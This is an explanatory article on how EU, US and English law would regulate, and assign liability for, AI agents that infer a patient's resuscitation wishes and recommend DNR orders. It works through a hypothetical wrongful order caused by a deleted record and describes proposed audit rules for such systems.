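Regulators may also have to approve the agent as a product. In the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. This definition probably covers a tool that calculates Mr Dunne's chance of surviving CPR, but probably not an archive that only displays his words. A system that estimates his wishes and recommends a DNR order is harder to classify because it predicts a choice rather than a disease.

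If the agent is a medical device, it goes into the highest risk class when the treatment decisions it informs could cause death, and an outside body has to assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also treats AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk. The Act requires their makers to manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, but these duties had not begun to apply to medical devices by October 2026.

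EU data-protection law already applies. Health data need a specific legal basis, such as explicit consent, and people have a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means. This rule may still apply when a doctor signs off on the decision. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By analogy, if a ward writes a DNR order whenever the agent's estimate passes 80%, producing that estimate may count as an automated decision.

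US federal law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if it advises health professionals and lets them review the basis for its advice. An agent that shows the ward doctor dated quotations has a better claim to this exemption than one that gives her only a percentage. A version that advises the daughter would not qualify, because she is not a health professional. However, it is unclear whether estimating a patient's wishes is a medical purpose, and if it isn't, the agent would not need the exemption.

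Federal health privacy rules apply to hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. They generally do not cover an app that Mr Dunne buys and uses by himself, though consumer-protection and state privacy laws may. His most personal statements could therefore have less protection while he is making them in the app than after a hospital imports them.

Some states have begun to reserve particular decisions for people. A California law in force since 2025 requires a licensed clinician, not an AI system, to make a health insurer's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. A 2025 Illinois law bars AI systems from making therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy. Neither law is aimed at DNR orders in hospitals, where the definitions of a proxy already leave the decision to people.

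### Who answers for one wrongful order?

Suppose Mr Dunne told the agent that he wanted CPR if he had at least a 10% chance of going home. A software update then deletes the record of this preference. The ward doctor puts Mr Dunne's chance at 15%, and the agent recommends a DNR order. His daughter agrees, the doctor writes the order, and Mr Dunne dies that night when his heart stops.

A lawyer would look first at the doctor, because she wrote the order. In England the usual question in a negligence claim is whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did, and the agent's recommendation would not be a defence in itself. The Mental Capacity Act protects a decision that she reasonably believed was in the patient's best interests, provided she had considered his wishes and consulted the right people, but it doesn't excuse negligence. Courts take consultation seriously. In *Winspear*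 (2015), the High Court found that a hospital had breached a disabled man's rights and failed to respect his family's role in his care by placing a DNR order at night without contacting his mother.

In Utah, the doctor's legal protection depends on whose decision she followed. The law shields a clinician who acts in good faith on a decision by another person she reasonably believes has authority to make it. If the daughter made the decision, the doctor is probably protected. If the doctor acted on the agent's recommendation alone, this protection doesn't cover her, because software is not a person. The law would also protect her for following a directive she reasonably believed was valid, but the agent's inference was not the patient's directive. The notes should therefore record who made the decision and which of the patient's statements it was based on, since "AI recommended DNR" would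 describe a decision that nobody had authority to make.

The hospital usually answers for its employees' negligence. It could also be directly at fault for installing the update without checking that patients' records were intact. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, wants hospitals to identify who authorised, reviewed and carried out each recommendation, and to log whether staff accepted, changed or rejected it. Without that log, the family might never learn that an entry had disappeared.

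The developer caused the original fault, but its liability is less settled. A new EU directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving negligence. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A separate proposal on AI liability would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Courts in the United States disagree about when software counts as a product, and in England it is also uncertain whether software supplied on its own does. The contract between the developer and the hospital may decide which of them finally pays.

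His daughter faces the least legal risk. Utah protects proxies who make a good-faith effort to follow the patient's wishes, and she had no way of knowing about the missing entry. In England, she had no power to decide unless he had made her his attorney, so the doctor could not use her agreement to shift responsibility to her. But someone who deliberately falsifies a directive in Utah is liable for $25,000 or the actual damage, whichever is greater.

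Even a clear mistake may lead to no compensation. In an English negligence claim, the family would usually have to show that CPR would more likely than not have saved him. With a 15% chance, they could not. The House of Lords refused in 2005, in *Gregg v Scott*, to award damages for a reduced chance of survival in a case of delayed cancer diagnosis. Most patients do not survive CPR in hospital, so the same obstacle would defeat many claims over wrongful DNR orders. Some American states do compensate for a lost chance. If a court there valued the full loss at $1 million, a simple proportional award would be

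0.15 × $1,000,000 = $150,000

Utah also sets damages of at least $50,000 when a clinician or hospital intentionally breaks its duty to follow a patient's instructions, but a doctor who did not know about the missing entry would not have broken that duty intentionally. Developers and hospitals may therefore face little financial pressure to prevent this kind of error in the frailest patients, so the pressure would have to come from regulators and routine audits.

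### What hospitals are using

These questions are still hypothetical. In October 2025 the technology news site Ars Technica found that no hospital had deployed such a system. The site described early research by Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a computer scientist at UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system. Ahmad's paper from that month also reports no clinical deployment and attributes this to ethical and technical limitations. The NUS prototype is still in development, and the chatbot in the Hong Kong trial helps families plan but does not speak for a patient.

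Ahmad proposes rules for such systems but reports no results from one. He recommends using them only as decision aids. Clinicians and ethics oversight would review every recommendation, and any contested recommendation would go to an ethics review. Developers would penalise a wrong DNR recommendation more heavily in training than a wrong CPR recommendation. Ahmad accepts that it may be right never to use these systems if they prove unsafe or incompatible with human dignity.

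An accurate agent could fail one of the proposed audits, which looks for a gap of less than 5% between demographic groups in the agent's recommendations. If 40% of one group and 25% of another really would refuse CPR, an agent that was right about everybody would show a gap of 15 percentage points. Ahmad warns elsewhere in the paper that forcing equal rates can erase real differences in what people want. A hospital would learn more by testing the agent on patients who can still answer and comparing how often it wrongly predicts refusal in each group.
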